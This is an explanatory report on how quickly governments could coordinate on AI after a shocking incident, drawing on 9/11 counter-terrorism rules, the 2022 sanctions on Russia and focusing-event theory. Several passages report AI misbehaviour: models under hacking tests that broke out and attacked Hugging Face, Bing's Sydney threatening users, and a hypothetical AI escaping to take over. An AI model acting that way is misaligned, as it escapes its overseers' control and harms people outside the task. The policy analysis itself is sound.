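# How quickly can international coordination on AI emerge after a shocking incident?

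## What counts as fast coordination, and why would a shock produce it?

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) means governments working together to manage its risks, through anything from a joint statement to a treaty. Binding agreements are rare. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a report from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that an AI crisis could lead to significant change if decision-makers have prepared for one. Many people who work on AI risk similarly expect that a shock would convince governments the danger is real and lead them to act. Past shocks give this expectation mixed support.

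On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks of 11 September, the United Nations Security Council obliged all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and to freeze terrorists' funds. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), the meeting lasted from 10:50 to 10:53 p.m. By contrast, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic treaty on 20 May 2025, more than five years after WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency in January 2020. WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025) describes three years of intensive negotiation before the adoption. Official data put pandemic deaths at more than 7 million, as Chatham House notes, against about 3,000 in the September attacks, so the scale of the harm does not explain the difference.

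The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. It took 17 days to reach a decision in the Security Council, which can bind all UN members under Chapter VII of the UN Charter without ratification. The five years produced a text that states have yet to sign.

### Five clocks

"How fast?" therefore has several answers, and it helps to distinguish five periods. Four start at the event and end, respectively, at its disclosure, the first joint act, a binding measure, and implementation. The fifth is how long the measure lasts.

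Disclosure comes first because governments cannot respond to an incident they do not know about. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. An incident and its cause can thus become public on different dates. The second date usually matters more for diplomacy, because until then no government knows whom to approach.

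The first joint act is the first measure that several governments take together after a shock, whether or not it is binding. The UN Security Council passed resolution 1368 on 12 September 2001, one day after the September 11 attacks.

A binding measure is one that states are legally required to carry out. The September 11 attacks produced one in 17 days, and the pandemic treaty is not yet binding. The treaty opens for signature only after the World Health Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits, and it enters into force only after 60 ratifications, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025), a release from WHO's regional office for the Americas. Member states now aim to have the annex ready for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

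Implementation is the point at which states do what they agreed to do. Its timing is the hardest to measure, because states rarely all act on one date. The 2001 resolution called on states to report their steps to a new committee within 90 days, but that deadline applied to the reports and is only indirect evidence of when accounts were frozen.

Whether a measure lasts matters because governments can adopt it in a hurry and drop it when attention moves on. Some measures have a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless governments renew them, but the 2001 resolution has none. Institutions can last too. The G20 group of large economies and the Financial Stability Board took on their present roles in the financial crisis of 2007–08, and Chatham House still considers both central to financial coordination almost 20 years later.

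### What governments can agree on

Speed also depends on how much governments are trying to commit to. The forms below run from the weakest legal commitment to the strongest.

| Form | What governments commit to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | A shared position, with no duty to act | The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised the risks of the most capable AI models |
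| Communication channel | A way to reach each other in an emergency | The Moscow–Washington hotline of June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis |
| Parallel national action | Similar steps at about the same time, each under national law | Emergency lending and bank guarantees in the US and Europe in 2008, which Chatham House describes as highly centralised |
| Soft-law standard | A common rule without legal force, which states adopt under pressure from peers or markets | The Basel III framework on bank capital, after the same crisis |
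| Binding decision | A legal duty that an existing body imposes on its members | Security Council resolution 1373, the 17-day measure of 2001 |
| Treaty with verification | A legal duty that each state accepts by ratifying, plus checks on compliance | The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, with international inspectors |

The order reflects legal strength, which is a poor guide to effect. Basel III obliges no state in international law, yet it changed how regulators supervise banks in much of the world. Speed also does not fall steadily from top to bottom, since the binding decision of 2001 took 17 days and the hotline took eight months. The Security Council could move that fast because it had standing authority, a legal power that exists before the shock and needs no new law or treaty.

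For AI, the bottom row is the furthest from being achieved. The United States and China dominate the technology, and Chatham House argues that the US, which hosts many of the largest AI companies, has no incentive to constrain them by international agreement when it could regulate them at home. It also says that China objects to verification provisions. Proposals that rely on a crisis depend, in effect, on the crisis changing both countries' calculations.

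### How a shock can move governments

Political scientists call the kind of event that might produce fast coordination a "focusing event". The American scholar John Kingdon coined the term in a 1984 book on how the US government takes up some issues and not others. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his theory as three streams that run through politics, each largely independent of the others. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention, the policy stream holds proposals, and the politics stream holds the national mood, the balance of parties and the preferences of interest groups. Large changes become possible when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, a short period that Kingdon called a policy window. Someone still has to join the three, and the people who try, in or out of government,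 are called "policy entrepreneurs".

A disaster acts mainly on the problem stream. Officials may ignore a danger documented in statistics for years, until an accident makes it concrete. Kingdon defined a focusing event loosely enough to include a symbol that catches on or a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster*, which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, made the idea easier to test by giving a narrower definition. Under that definition, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, the harm falls on a definable area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time.

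Events of this kind can break long deadlocks, as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska did in Congress, leading to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But school shootings in the United States also draw wide attention and seldom change the law, because the issue divides people so sharply that each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues report research suggesting that a single event tends not to open a window for policy change, and that windows open as experience with a problem accumulates. They list several things that make an event more powerful: suddenness, severity, a framing that narrows the range of solutions, and the institutions already in place. They also caution against treating every new law as evidence that lawmakers learned from the event, since many just send more money to existing programmes.

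Delay helps the opponents of change, because concern peaks in what the political scientist Anthony Downs called "alarmed discovery" and then fades as the drawbacks of the remedies become apparent. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) describes how advocates rush to attach an existing proposal to the new problem, while defenders of the status quo try to slow the process until the alarm has passed. This pattern is the best theoretical reason to expect coordination after a shock to come quickly or not at all, though the pandemic treaty shows that a slow process can survive the loss of attention.

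Scholars disagree about whether COVID-19 was a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that it fits the definition poorly, because experts had expected a pandemic and because it spread over months and across the whole world. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls it a prime example. This matters for AI because harm could come from a single sudden event or from a series of incidents, each only slightly worse than the last, and most of the theory concerns single sudden events.

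The WannaCry attack of May 2017 was a shock that filled only the problem stream. WannaCry was ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files and demands payment for their release. Within a day it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. Chatham House puts the cost at £92 million for Britain's National Health Service and around $8 billion worldwide. The policy stream was close to empty at the international level, because no institution had jurisdiction over such attacks or a mechanism ready. The politics stream was also weak, because a researcher stopped the spread that same evening by buying a domain name, and governments formally attributed the attack to a North Korean-linked group only after the urgency had gone. Very little international governance followed. The outcome was better within Britain, where a recently created National Cyber Security Centre had the expertise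 to coordinate the response and the government later centralised its handling of cyber crises.

Kingdon built the theory from interviews about health and transport policy in one country. International coordination is harder because the streams have to meet in several capitals during the same few weeks. Chatham House adapts the theory by asking whether governments see the incident as a shared crisis, whether someone has authority that the others accept, whether channels for joint decisions already exist, and whether the main powers' incentives align. A shock can create a sense of shared crisis within hours and concentrate authority for a while, but it rarely creates channels where none existed.

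A shocking incident may do little to change the incentive to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people across most kinds of work. In the model, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a competitor compares the two positions. An incident that raises everyone's estimate of that harm therefore leaves the pressure to deploy first almost unchanged. If a competitor believes its own system is safer than its rival's, the incident speeds up the race. The result depends on the strong assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. The paper makes an exception for a shock severe enough that regulators impose liability for harm, because liability changes the payoffs.

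### Warning shots

Writers on AI usually speak of a "warning shot" rather than a focusing event. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an early attempt to define the term for AI, described a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial share of governments, AI researchers and other relevant actors much more worried about existential risk from AI, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. "Substantial" meant that more than half of the sceptics changed their minds. One example was an AI system that escapes and tries to take over the world but gets no further than North Korea. Kokotajlo thought such cases implausible, since few systems would be capable enough to frighten people but not capable enough to succeed, and a system in that range would probably wait. A commenter in the same discussion thought the definition too strict,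 because COVID-19 would probably not count under it as a warning shot for worse pandemics. The commenter expected plenty of smaller failures, such as AI employees embezzling funds, and thought these would persuade most people that something was seriously wrong.

Later definitions differ. EA Forum's *Warning shot*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of the effective altruism movement, reserves the term for a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk by raising concern about later catastrophes. It uses "warning sign" for lesser events that raise concern and for persuasive books.

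In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (2024), the essayist Gwern objects to the whole idea of a warning shot, calling it "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". On this view, people who say they will take a risk seriously after a warning shot are saying that they will believe in the risk once something makes them believe in it. The event itself doesn't settle the question, because people can read a near miss as a sign of danger or as proof that the system worked. Gwern notes that some people cite the nuclear near misses of the Cold War as evidence that there was never much to fear. The essay's main case is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Some observers were alarmed, while others saw a bug that was easy to patch, and before long people were making jokes and songs about it.

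Actual deaths might not settle the matter either. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that probably no one could trace an AI-caused pandemic to AI, because the origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved.

Gwern's objection defeats any definition that includes the response to the event, including Kokotajlo's. Disaster researchers faced the same problem. Birkland refers to "potential" focusing events because nobody can know how focal an event was until its effects have appeared. Birkland therefore describes an event by features visible at the start and measures its consequences over the following two years. AI incidents can be separated from the responses to them in a similar way. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines a warning shot as a public display of misalignment that falls short of existential catastrophe, where misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did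 not intend. This definition does not mention a response, but it leaves out deliberate misuse by people.

A broader definition avoids most of the circularity. It counts as a warning shot any event that makes a larger future danger vivid to the public and to governments without itself being the worst case. This is still a little circular because vividness is a reaction, but researchers can measure that reaction separately from policy, as DeLeo and colleagues did for epidemics by counting mentions in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*. The definition leaves open whether governments then coordinate.

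The Hugging Face incident fits this definition, and the argument over it went much as Gwern would have predicted. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, published three days after OpenAI's announcement, Booth (2026) reported that many people were calling the incident a warning shot. OpenAI used the phrase too (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). Booth also reported that observers considered it the first real case of a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. The immediate damage was limited. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) rejected the story of an AI gone rogue and argued that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Both sides accept that the break-in happened but disagree about what it is evidence of.

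## How were sanctions on Russia agreed within days in 2022?

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it was clear to other governments what had happened and who was responsible. Within four days, the United States and the European Union had banned transactions with Russia's central bank, putting about $300 billion of its reserves out of reach. Officials had begun work on sanctions the previous autumn, but the measures they prepared were quite different from those they improvised.

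### From the invasion to the SWIFT ban

Sanctions began before the invasion. On 21 February Russia recognised two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent states. The United States restricted dealings in Russian government debt the next day, according to the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2022). The EU adopted a first package of sanctions on 23 February, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU adopts two new sanctions packages* (2022). EU leaders endorsed a second package on 24 February, the day of the invasion, and the Council of the EU, in which national ministers vote, adopted the legal texts late the next evening. Also on 24 February, the U.S. Treasury (2022) announced restrictions on Russia's ten largest financial institutions, and new US export controls took effect. Mattingly's CNN reconstruction, *Inside the Biden administration's monthslong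 effort to build a multi-country coalition*, reports that more than 30 countries, with over half of the world's economic output, had joined in within hours of the invasion.

These first packages left out the two measures that later drew the most attention. On 24 February, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, publicly demanded that Russia lose access to SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. President Biden replied that the rest of Europe did not want this for now. Europe's position had changed by Saturday 26 February, when the United States, Canada, Britain and the EU's three largest economies, Germany, France and Italy, joined the European Commission in issuing the *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures* (2022). They committed to removing selected Russian banks from SWIFT and to preventing Russia's central bank from using its reserves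 to blunt the sanctions. *Western countries pledge sanctions related to SWIFT & Russia’s Central Bank* (US Trade Monitor, 2022) reports that Japan joined the next day.

The statement had no legal force. The same day, a US official told reporters that governments were still deciding how to restrict Russia's central bank and which banks to cut off (White House, *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official*, 2022).

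The law followed on Monday 28 February, when the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022) prohibited transactions related to the reserves and assets of Russia's central bank, effective immediately in every member state. The United States issued its own ban that day, in the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022). Removing banks from SWIFT took longer. Ministers adopted the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345* (2022) on 1 March and published it the next day. From 12 March, 16 days after the invasion, it barred anyone from providing financial messaging services to seven banks, including VTB, Russia's second largest.

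Legally, the sanctions were parallel national measures, except in the EU, where a common rule bound the member states. Any other coalition member could have withdrawn without breaching a treaty.

### How the measures work

A country's foreign reserves are mostly deposits and securities held abroad, in other countries' currencies. When the rouble falls, Russia's central bank can support it by buying roubles with dollars or euros. If the law forbids American, European and British banks to deal with the central bank, it has almost nobody to trade with in those currencies and cannot use the reserves, though Russia still owns them.

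Russia had prepared for sanctions by building up more than $630 billion in reserves. The US official on the 26 February call claimed that the measure would affect all of it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains in *How America Wasted Its Most Powerful Economic Weapon* (2025) that the measure affected only about half, because only about half was in dollars, euros and pounds. Daleep Singh, who coordinated the sanctions at the White House as deputy national security adviser for international economics, later put the amount affected at about $300 billion (Singh (2023), in *Statement by Daleep Singh*).

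Banks use SWIFT to tell each other to make or expect payments, but it doesn't move the money itself. About 11,000 banks are members. A bank that loses access can still send instructions by telephone or fax, but the US official expected most foreign banks to stop dealing with any bank that was cut off. Because SWIFT is a Belgian company, the decision to cut banks off fell to the EU, and Washington could not make it alone.

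European countries also wanted to keep paying for Russian gas and oil. The official described two ways to allow this. SWIFT might be able to identify and exempt energy payments, or governments could cut off only banks that handled few of them. The final list seems to follow the second approach. It leaves out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which accounts for 37% of the country's financial system, according to Riddle's *An unprecedented response to Russia’s war in Ukraine*.

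Reserve currencies and bank messaging are chokepoints, meaning services or products controlled by so few parties that those parties can cut others off. CNAS (2022) calculated that the currencies of the sanctioning states make up 95% of the world's foreign exchange reserves. Russia could have held more gold or Chinese yuan, but it had few other places to put $630 billion.

The export controls took advantage of foreign manufacturers' reliance on American technology. Under the US foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can fall under American law if its maker used certain American software, technology or equipment. A chip made in Asia may therefore need a US licence before anyone can ship it to Russia. The US had already used the rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The US Commerce Department extended it to Russia as a whole in the Bureau of Industry and Security's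 *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022). The controls covered electronics, computers, telecommunications, sensors, avionics, and marine and aerospace equipment, and officials would refuse most licence applications.

The Commerce Department exempted countries that committed to similar controls. The first list contained the 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and a country could qualify before its own rules were in place. By joining, an allied government kept authority over its own companies, which would otherwise have been subject to US controls. The arrangement also let the United States act on the first day without waiting for every partner's legislation.

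### The planning began in October 2021

A group of US officials began working on the sanctions in October 2021, after classified intelligence showed Russian forces gathering around Ukraine, as Mattingly reported. By mid-November officials from the White House and the Treasury, State and Commerce departments were approaching allies. In early February a small team visited Britain, France, Belgium and Germany to settle the remaining details. Coordination took between four and five months from the start of this work.

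Much of that time went on technical matters. The *Wall Street Journal*'s *Unprecedented coordination from late November set the stage for aggressive sanctions* describes how Singh worked with Björn Seibert, the chief aide to the European Commission's president. Seibert met national representatives four or five at a time, to limit leaks, in sessions that became known as "confessionals". He used them to learn which exports each country was willing to restrict and what legal or political obstacles it faced. EU specialists needed three days just to match American export codes to European ones. The EU also stood to lose more trade, since it exported about $100 billion of goods to Russia a year and the United States less than $10 billion.

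The United States shared its intelligence with allies to persuade them that the threat was real, with mixed results. By the autumn, new intelligence suggested that Putin wanted Kyiv, not just a strip of land to Crimea, but many in the American political elite were highly sceptical, according to Taipei Times (2026). European officials were also sceptical. Some NATO governments never recognised the danger of a full invasion, which HCSS's *Blinded by Bias* (2025), a study from a Dutch security institute, attributes mostly to how they interpreted the evidence. On 3 February, three weeks before the invasion, European Business Review's *EU faces a complex task as it tries to agree Russia sanctions* (2022) described the EU's sanctions talks as far from complete.

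Governments could prepare sanctions together without agreeing on how likely an invasion was, because the sanctions would apply only if Russia invaded. A minister who thought Putin was bluffing could approve a list of penalties and expect never to use it. The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, pressed reluctant allies by telling them they would not want to be holdouts once people were dying in Ukraine. They all signed on to the export controls before the invasion, according to the Associated Press reconstruction *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine* (Boak, 2022).

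Most of these accounts rely on American officials, who had reason to stress their own foresight, and the accounts conflict in places. Singh (2024), in *Hollow Myths and Harsh Realities*, recalled that even as Russian tanks crossed the border it was "no sure thing" that partners would impose severe sanctions. Raimondo's account and Singh's are compatible if the allies had agreed what to stop exporting but had not decided how far to go against Russia's finances. European governments had done some planning of their own. An EU diplomat told Boak that members had been consulting for months, and in January was already describing an export ban as a possible penalty.

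### The reserve freeze was improvised

Long preparation explains the export controls better than the freeze. US officials did not raise the freeze with allies before the invasion, because a leak would have given Russia time to move its money. The Japan Times (2023) reports that the team of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had a plan but kept it to itself. According to CNAS, neither US nor European officials had examined the option thoroughly because it was so extreme. A few people in the White House probably had a plan that the rest of the government had not tested. Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, feared that a freeze would drive other countries away from the dollar, and agreed only after a call from Mario Draghi, Italy's prime minister and a former head of the European Central Bank.

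On the evening of the invasion, Zelensky told EU leaders by video link that they might be seeing him alive for the last time. Singh credits that address with creating the emotion needed for decisive action. Hundreds of thousands of people protesting in European cities added to the pressure. According to the WSJ, officials also learned that Russia's central bank had been asking the institutions that held its assets about moving them. Because it was the weekend, governments had until markets opened on Monday, 28 February, to block the assets. Negotiators in Brussels agreed the text of the blocking order at 3:30 that morning.

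The invasion led allies to agree on sanctions that months of diplomacy had not produced. They had discussed a SWIFT ban but set it aside to preserve their unity, and they had not discussed freezing Russia's central bank reserves at all. Planning still helped, because the same officials had been talking almost daily since the winter and had just carried out a first package of sanctions together. Mattingly's sources thought this had built the trust that let governments go further, but that is hard to test because we can't observe what would have happened without the preparation.

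How quickly a measure took effect also depended on its design. One of the prepared measures barred US banks from keeping accounts for Sberbank. The Treasury issued it on 24 February but gave banks until 26 March to comply, according to the Federal Register. The freeze, however, had to take effect immediately, because Russia would otherwise have moved the money.

| Measure | Allied agreement before the invasion | When it took effect |
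|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Agreed | 24 February, for the US rule |
| US ban on accounts for Sberbank | Part of the prepared package | 26 March |
| Ban on central bank transactions | None, because the US kept it secret | 28 February |
| Removal of seven banks from SWIFT | Discussed and left out | 12 March |
| Oil price cap | Energy sanctions ruled out | December 2022 |

### Powers and precedents from 2014

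No legislature had to pass a law for any of the February measures. The US Treasury acted under Executive Order 14024, which Biden had signed in April 2021 using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. That law lets a president who has declared a national emergency block foreign transactions. The Commerce Department amended its existing export regulations. It had reorganised the rules on foreign-made goods before the invasion, which made them easier to extend to Russia, as the law firm Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items* noted at the time. In Congress, a bipartisan group of senators tried in January to impose sanctions before any invasion, but the effort collapsed in a dispute over timing and scale.

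The EU also had a procedure ready. Its foreign policy chief and the Commission prepare proposals, and the Council adopts them, according to SUERF (2023), a European association of financial researchers. All 27 governments must agree, so a single refusal can stop a package. The EU has used the same two treaty articles as the legal basis for sanctions against Russia since 2014, according to *Overview of EU sanctions against Russia and Belarus* (Caponetti, 2026).

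The response to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 shows that legal powers alone do not produce speed. Russia annexed Crimea in March, and the EU adopted its main regulation on economic sanctions on 31 July, more than four months later, even though it had the same treaty articles and procedure as in 2022. The 2014 measures were also weaker, as the United States did not put any major Russian bank on its list for full blocking.

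But the regulation stayed in force, and in 2022 it saved a lot of drafting. The EU's ban on central bank transactions was three paragraphs added to an article of the 2014 text. The SWIFT ban was another amendment to the same regulation, and officials looked for the idea to the earlier disconnection of Iranian banks, which the White House called "the Iran model". Singh and Wally Adeyemo, the deputy treasury secretary, had also both worked on the 2014 sanctions. Officials told CNN that the two came away understanding Russia's weak points and the importance of keeping allies on board.

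### The oil price cap took until December

Energy is a useful comparison because the coalition, the target and most of the legal powers were the same. Europe bought nearly half of its natural gas and a quarter of its crude oil from Russia, and the allies had agreed before the invasion to leave energy out of the sanctions. Boak cites an estimate that EU countries paid Russia more than €13.3 billion for fossil fuels in the first three weeks of the war. Poland and the Baltic states wanted the harshest possible sanctions, while Germany and Italy depended heavily on Russian gas. The United States, which needed Russian energy much less, banned imports of it in early March.

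An embargo might also have backfired. If less Russian oil reached a tight market, the price could rise enough to leave Russia with more money. The G7 group of large industrial democracies and its partners settled on a price cap, which allowed Western companies to ship, insure and finance Russian oil only if the buyer paid no more than a set price, initially $60 a barrel for crude. The cap took effect in December 2022, more than nine months after the invasion.

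The coalition had plenty of leverage, since companies in G7 countries held about 90% of the market for these services, according to Singh, with Britain and the EU dominant in shipping insurance. The delay came from the cost to the coalition's own members and the difficulty of cutting Russia's income while keeping its oil on the market. Singh later called the cap a product of compromise that is complex to enforce. Governments moved within days on finance and technology, where Russia depended on the coalition far more than the coalition depended on Russia.

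### A coalition against Russia

The sanctions did not require Russia's consent, so they are a limited precedent for AI. A coalition that controlled the supply of AI chips might similarly cut off a country or company it considered reckless. But if the United States and China both restricted their own most capable AI models, each would have to accept limits on itself and trust the other to comply. The events of February 2022 do not show that governments can reach that kind of agreement in a weekend.

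By the second day of the war, it was clear that sanctions could not come through the United Nations. On 25 February Russia vetoed a Security Council draft resolution by Albania and the United States that would have deplored the invasion as a violation of the UN Charter. Eleven of the 15 members voted in favour, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis*. The draft had 81 co-sponsors, as Security Council Report's *S/2022/155* (2022) notes. The Council could bind every state in 2001 because no permanent member objected, but in 2022 the aggressor was a permanent member and could veto even a condemnation.

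The coalition was therefore voluntary, and it eventually included almost 40 countries. South Korea and Taiwan joined, as did Switzerland, despite its tradition of neutrality. China, India, Turkey and most of Africa, Latin America and the Middle East did not join. Some leaders doubted that sanctions would change Putin's mind, and others regarded them as an illegitimate use of economic force, as Singh acknowledged in 2024.

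The absence of countries outside the coalition mattered little in the first week, because the coalition needed only the currencies, companies and technology it controlled. It mattered more once Russia had time to find other suppliers. On 26 February 2022, a White House official told reporters that China did not seem to be coming to Russia's rescue. By 2023, according to Singh's figures, 90% of Russia's imported semiconductors and microelectronics were passing through China.

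## How did 9/11 lead to binding financial rules in 17 days?

Within 17 days of 9/11, the UN Security Council adopted rules against the financing of terrorism that named no country and bound every UN member, including Russia and China. The coalition that sanctioned Russia in 2022, by contrast, could not bind countries outside it. The Council could act this quickly partly because most of the rules' content already existed in documents that few governments had acted on.

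### From the attacks to the new rules

The Council met the day after the attacks and unanimously adopted resolution 1368. The resolution condemned the attacks, called on all states to work together urgently (United Nations, 2001), and recognised the right of self-defence. It created no new duties, but it described any act of international terrorism as a threat to international peace and security, the kind of finding the UN Charter requires before the Council can use its strongest powers. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, passed its own condemnation the same day.

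The United States then acted alone. On 23 September President George W. Bush signed Executive Order 13224, which froze the American assets of 27 people and organisations and let the Treasury add more. Its main legal basis was the emergency powers act of 1977, which Biden later used against Russia. Foreign banks that served anyone on the list risked losing access to American markets. But the order could freeze money directly only where American law applied, so the United States needed other governments to do the same.

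The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 on the evening of Friday 28 September. The official record, *4385th meeting* (2001), says the meeting ran from 9:55 to 10 p.m., about an hour earlier than the UN press release does. The French ambassador, who was presiding, noted that members had prepared the draft in earlier consultations and asked whether anyone objected to a vote. Nobody did, and all 15 members raised their hands in favour without giving speeches. They had negotiated in private during the preceding days.

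| Date | Days after the attacks | Step | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2001 | 1 | Security Council resolution 1368 | No new duties |
| 23 September | 12 | US asset-freezing order | Binding under US law |
| 28 September | 17 | Security Council resolution 1373 | Binding on all UN members |
| 31 October | 50 | Eight recommendations from the Financial Action Task Force | Soft law |
| 10 April 2002 | 211 | Terrorist Financing Convention enters into force | Binding on states that ratify it |

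### What resolution 1373 requires

The verbs in the resolution show which parts are binding. States have a legal duty to do what the Council "decides" they shall do, but not what it "calls upon" them to do.

The text begins with the financial duties. Every state must make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts. It must freeze "without delay" the funds of people who commit or attempt such acts, and of anyone acting on their behalf. It must also forbid people in its territory to make money or financial services available to them. Beyond finance, states must deny terrorists safe haven, punish terrorism as a serious crime, help each other's criminal investigations and control their borders effectively.

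The requests cover exchanging operational information, checking asylum seekers and joining the existing treaties on terrorism. The resolution also created the Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all 15 Council members, to collect reports from states and monitor how they carried out the resolution.

No state had to ratify the rules, because governments had agreed to carry out the UN Security Council's decisions when they joined the United Nations, under Article 25 of its Charter. Chapter VII allows the Council to order economic measures once it has found a threat to the peace. A decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France.

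The Council had used these powers many times, but always for a particular conflict or country. *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik, 2005) dates the change to resolution 1373, which created general and abstract obligations that bound all states immediately. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele writes in *From a War on Terrorism to Global Security Law* (Institute for Advanced Study) that the Council had previously told states how to act and urged them to sign treaties, but had not ordered them to change their domestic law. The resolution affected criminal law and domestic intelligence, which are among the areas that governments guard most closely.

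Even so, the resolution did not freeze any accounts by itself. In most countries, a parliament or ministry still had to write the rules that banks would follow.

### The text was mostly ready

The most important source was the International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism. The General Assembly had adopted it on 9 December 1999, and it needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, according to the United Nations' *Treaty on Suppression of Financing of Terrorism Comes into Force* (2002). UN News' *UN treaty to curb financing for terrorism comes into force* reports that the convention had 26 ratifications by April 2002, 22 of them made after the attacks, so only four states had ratified it in the 21 months before 11 September.

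The Council required every state to criminalise the convention's central offence. Under the convention, a person commits a crime by wilfully providing or collecting funds, by any means, directly or indirectly, with the intention that they should be used for terrorism or in the knowledge that they will be. Resolution 1373 repeats this almost word for word. Government lawyers had already negotiated the wording, so nobody had to reopen it in September 2001.

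But the Council left parts of the convention out of the resolution, including its definition of terrorism and its guarantee of fair treatment for suspects in custody. The convention defines terrorism by referring to nine earlier treaties and adding a general description of its own. *Security Council Resolution 1373, the Counter-Terrorism Committee, and the Fight Against Terrorism* (Rosand, 2003) explains that the sponsors wanted a text that would pass quickly. A definition would have brought into the Council a dispute that had already slowed the General Assembly's legal committee, where many governments wanted to exempt people resisting occupation. Leaving it out saved time, but governments then wrote their own definitions, which differed widely.

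Some of the other language came from the Council's own resolution 1269 of October 1999, which had asked states to suppress terrorist financing and deny safe haven to terrorists. Resolution 1373 made much of that request binding.

The Council had also imposed financial sanctions on the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, through resolution 1267 in October 1999. In December 2000 it extended the asset freeze to Osama bin Laden and people associated with him, including those in al-Qaeda. Governments therefore had nearly two years' practice in blocking accounts on the Council's instructions. Those sanctions applied to names on a list kept by a Council committee. The new resolution had no list, so each state had to identify terrorists itself.

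The United States wrote the first draft of resolution 1373 and pressed for a vote within days. When one government supplies a draft, it can save weeks because the others can respond to its wording instead of proposing their own. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream already contained proposals before the attacks, and the United States acted as the policy entrepreneur.

Available proposals only partly explain the speed. The convention had been open for signature since January 2000, but most governments had not treated it as urgent. The attacks made governments care much more about the same text.

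### Every permanent member had something to gain

The Security Council is most active when its most powerful members agree. *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Chesterman 2006), a report of a 2004 panel of diplomats and legal scholars, identifies the early 1990s and the months after 11 September as two such periods. It also mentions the Council's small size, which makes agreement easier.

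The permanent members had different reasons to support the resolution. The United States wanted to cut off al-Qaeda and needed foreign banks to help. Russia was fighting separatists in Chechnya, and China faced unrest among the Uighurs, a Muslim minority in its far west. Both governments called these opponents terrorists and could expect to benefit from a general duty to deny terrorists money and refuge. Britain and Botswana were the only countries that had already ratified all 12 international instruments against terrorism. France had suffered bombings by Algerian Islamists in the 1990s. The lack of a definition of terrorism also helped, because each government could vote for the resolution with its own enemies in mind.

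Scheppele's account of what happened afterwards confirms part of this picture. Many countries that had previously regarded Chechen nationalists and Uighurs as freedom fighters put them on their lists. That does not prove that Russia and China voted for the resolution for this reason, and because members said nothing at the meeting, there is no public explanation of any member's vote.

Which country was attacked also mattered. The United Nations' *Submissions Awaited from 17 Member States* (2002) records the African Union's observer telling the Council, a year after the attacks, that Algeria, Egypt and Tunisia had called for concerted action against terrorism a decade earlier and nobody had listened. The delegate from Burkina Faso said the world had not felt so strongly that it had a common enemy since the coalition against the Nazis. Terrorism had killed people for years in countries without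 a permanent seat, but the Council made general law about it when its most influential member was attacked.

Al-Qaeda had no vote or ally on the Security Council, so no permanent member had to accept a rule aimed mainly at itself. The Council discussed frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) in 2026, but the United States and China could each veto limits on their own companies.

### How the Financial Action Task Force applied pressure

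Resolution 1373 set goals for governments but gave little detail on how a bank should recognise a suspicious payment. That detail came from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. It dates from 1989, and in 2001 its members were 29 governments, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council.

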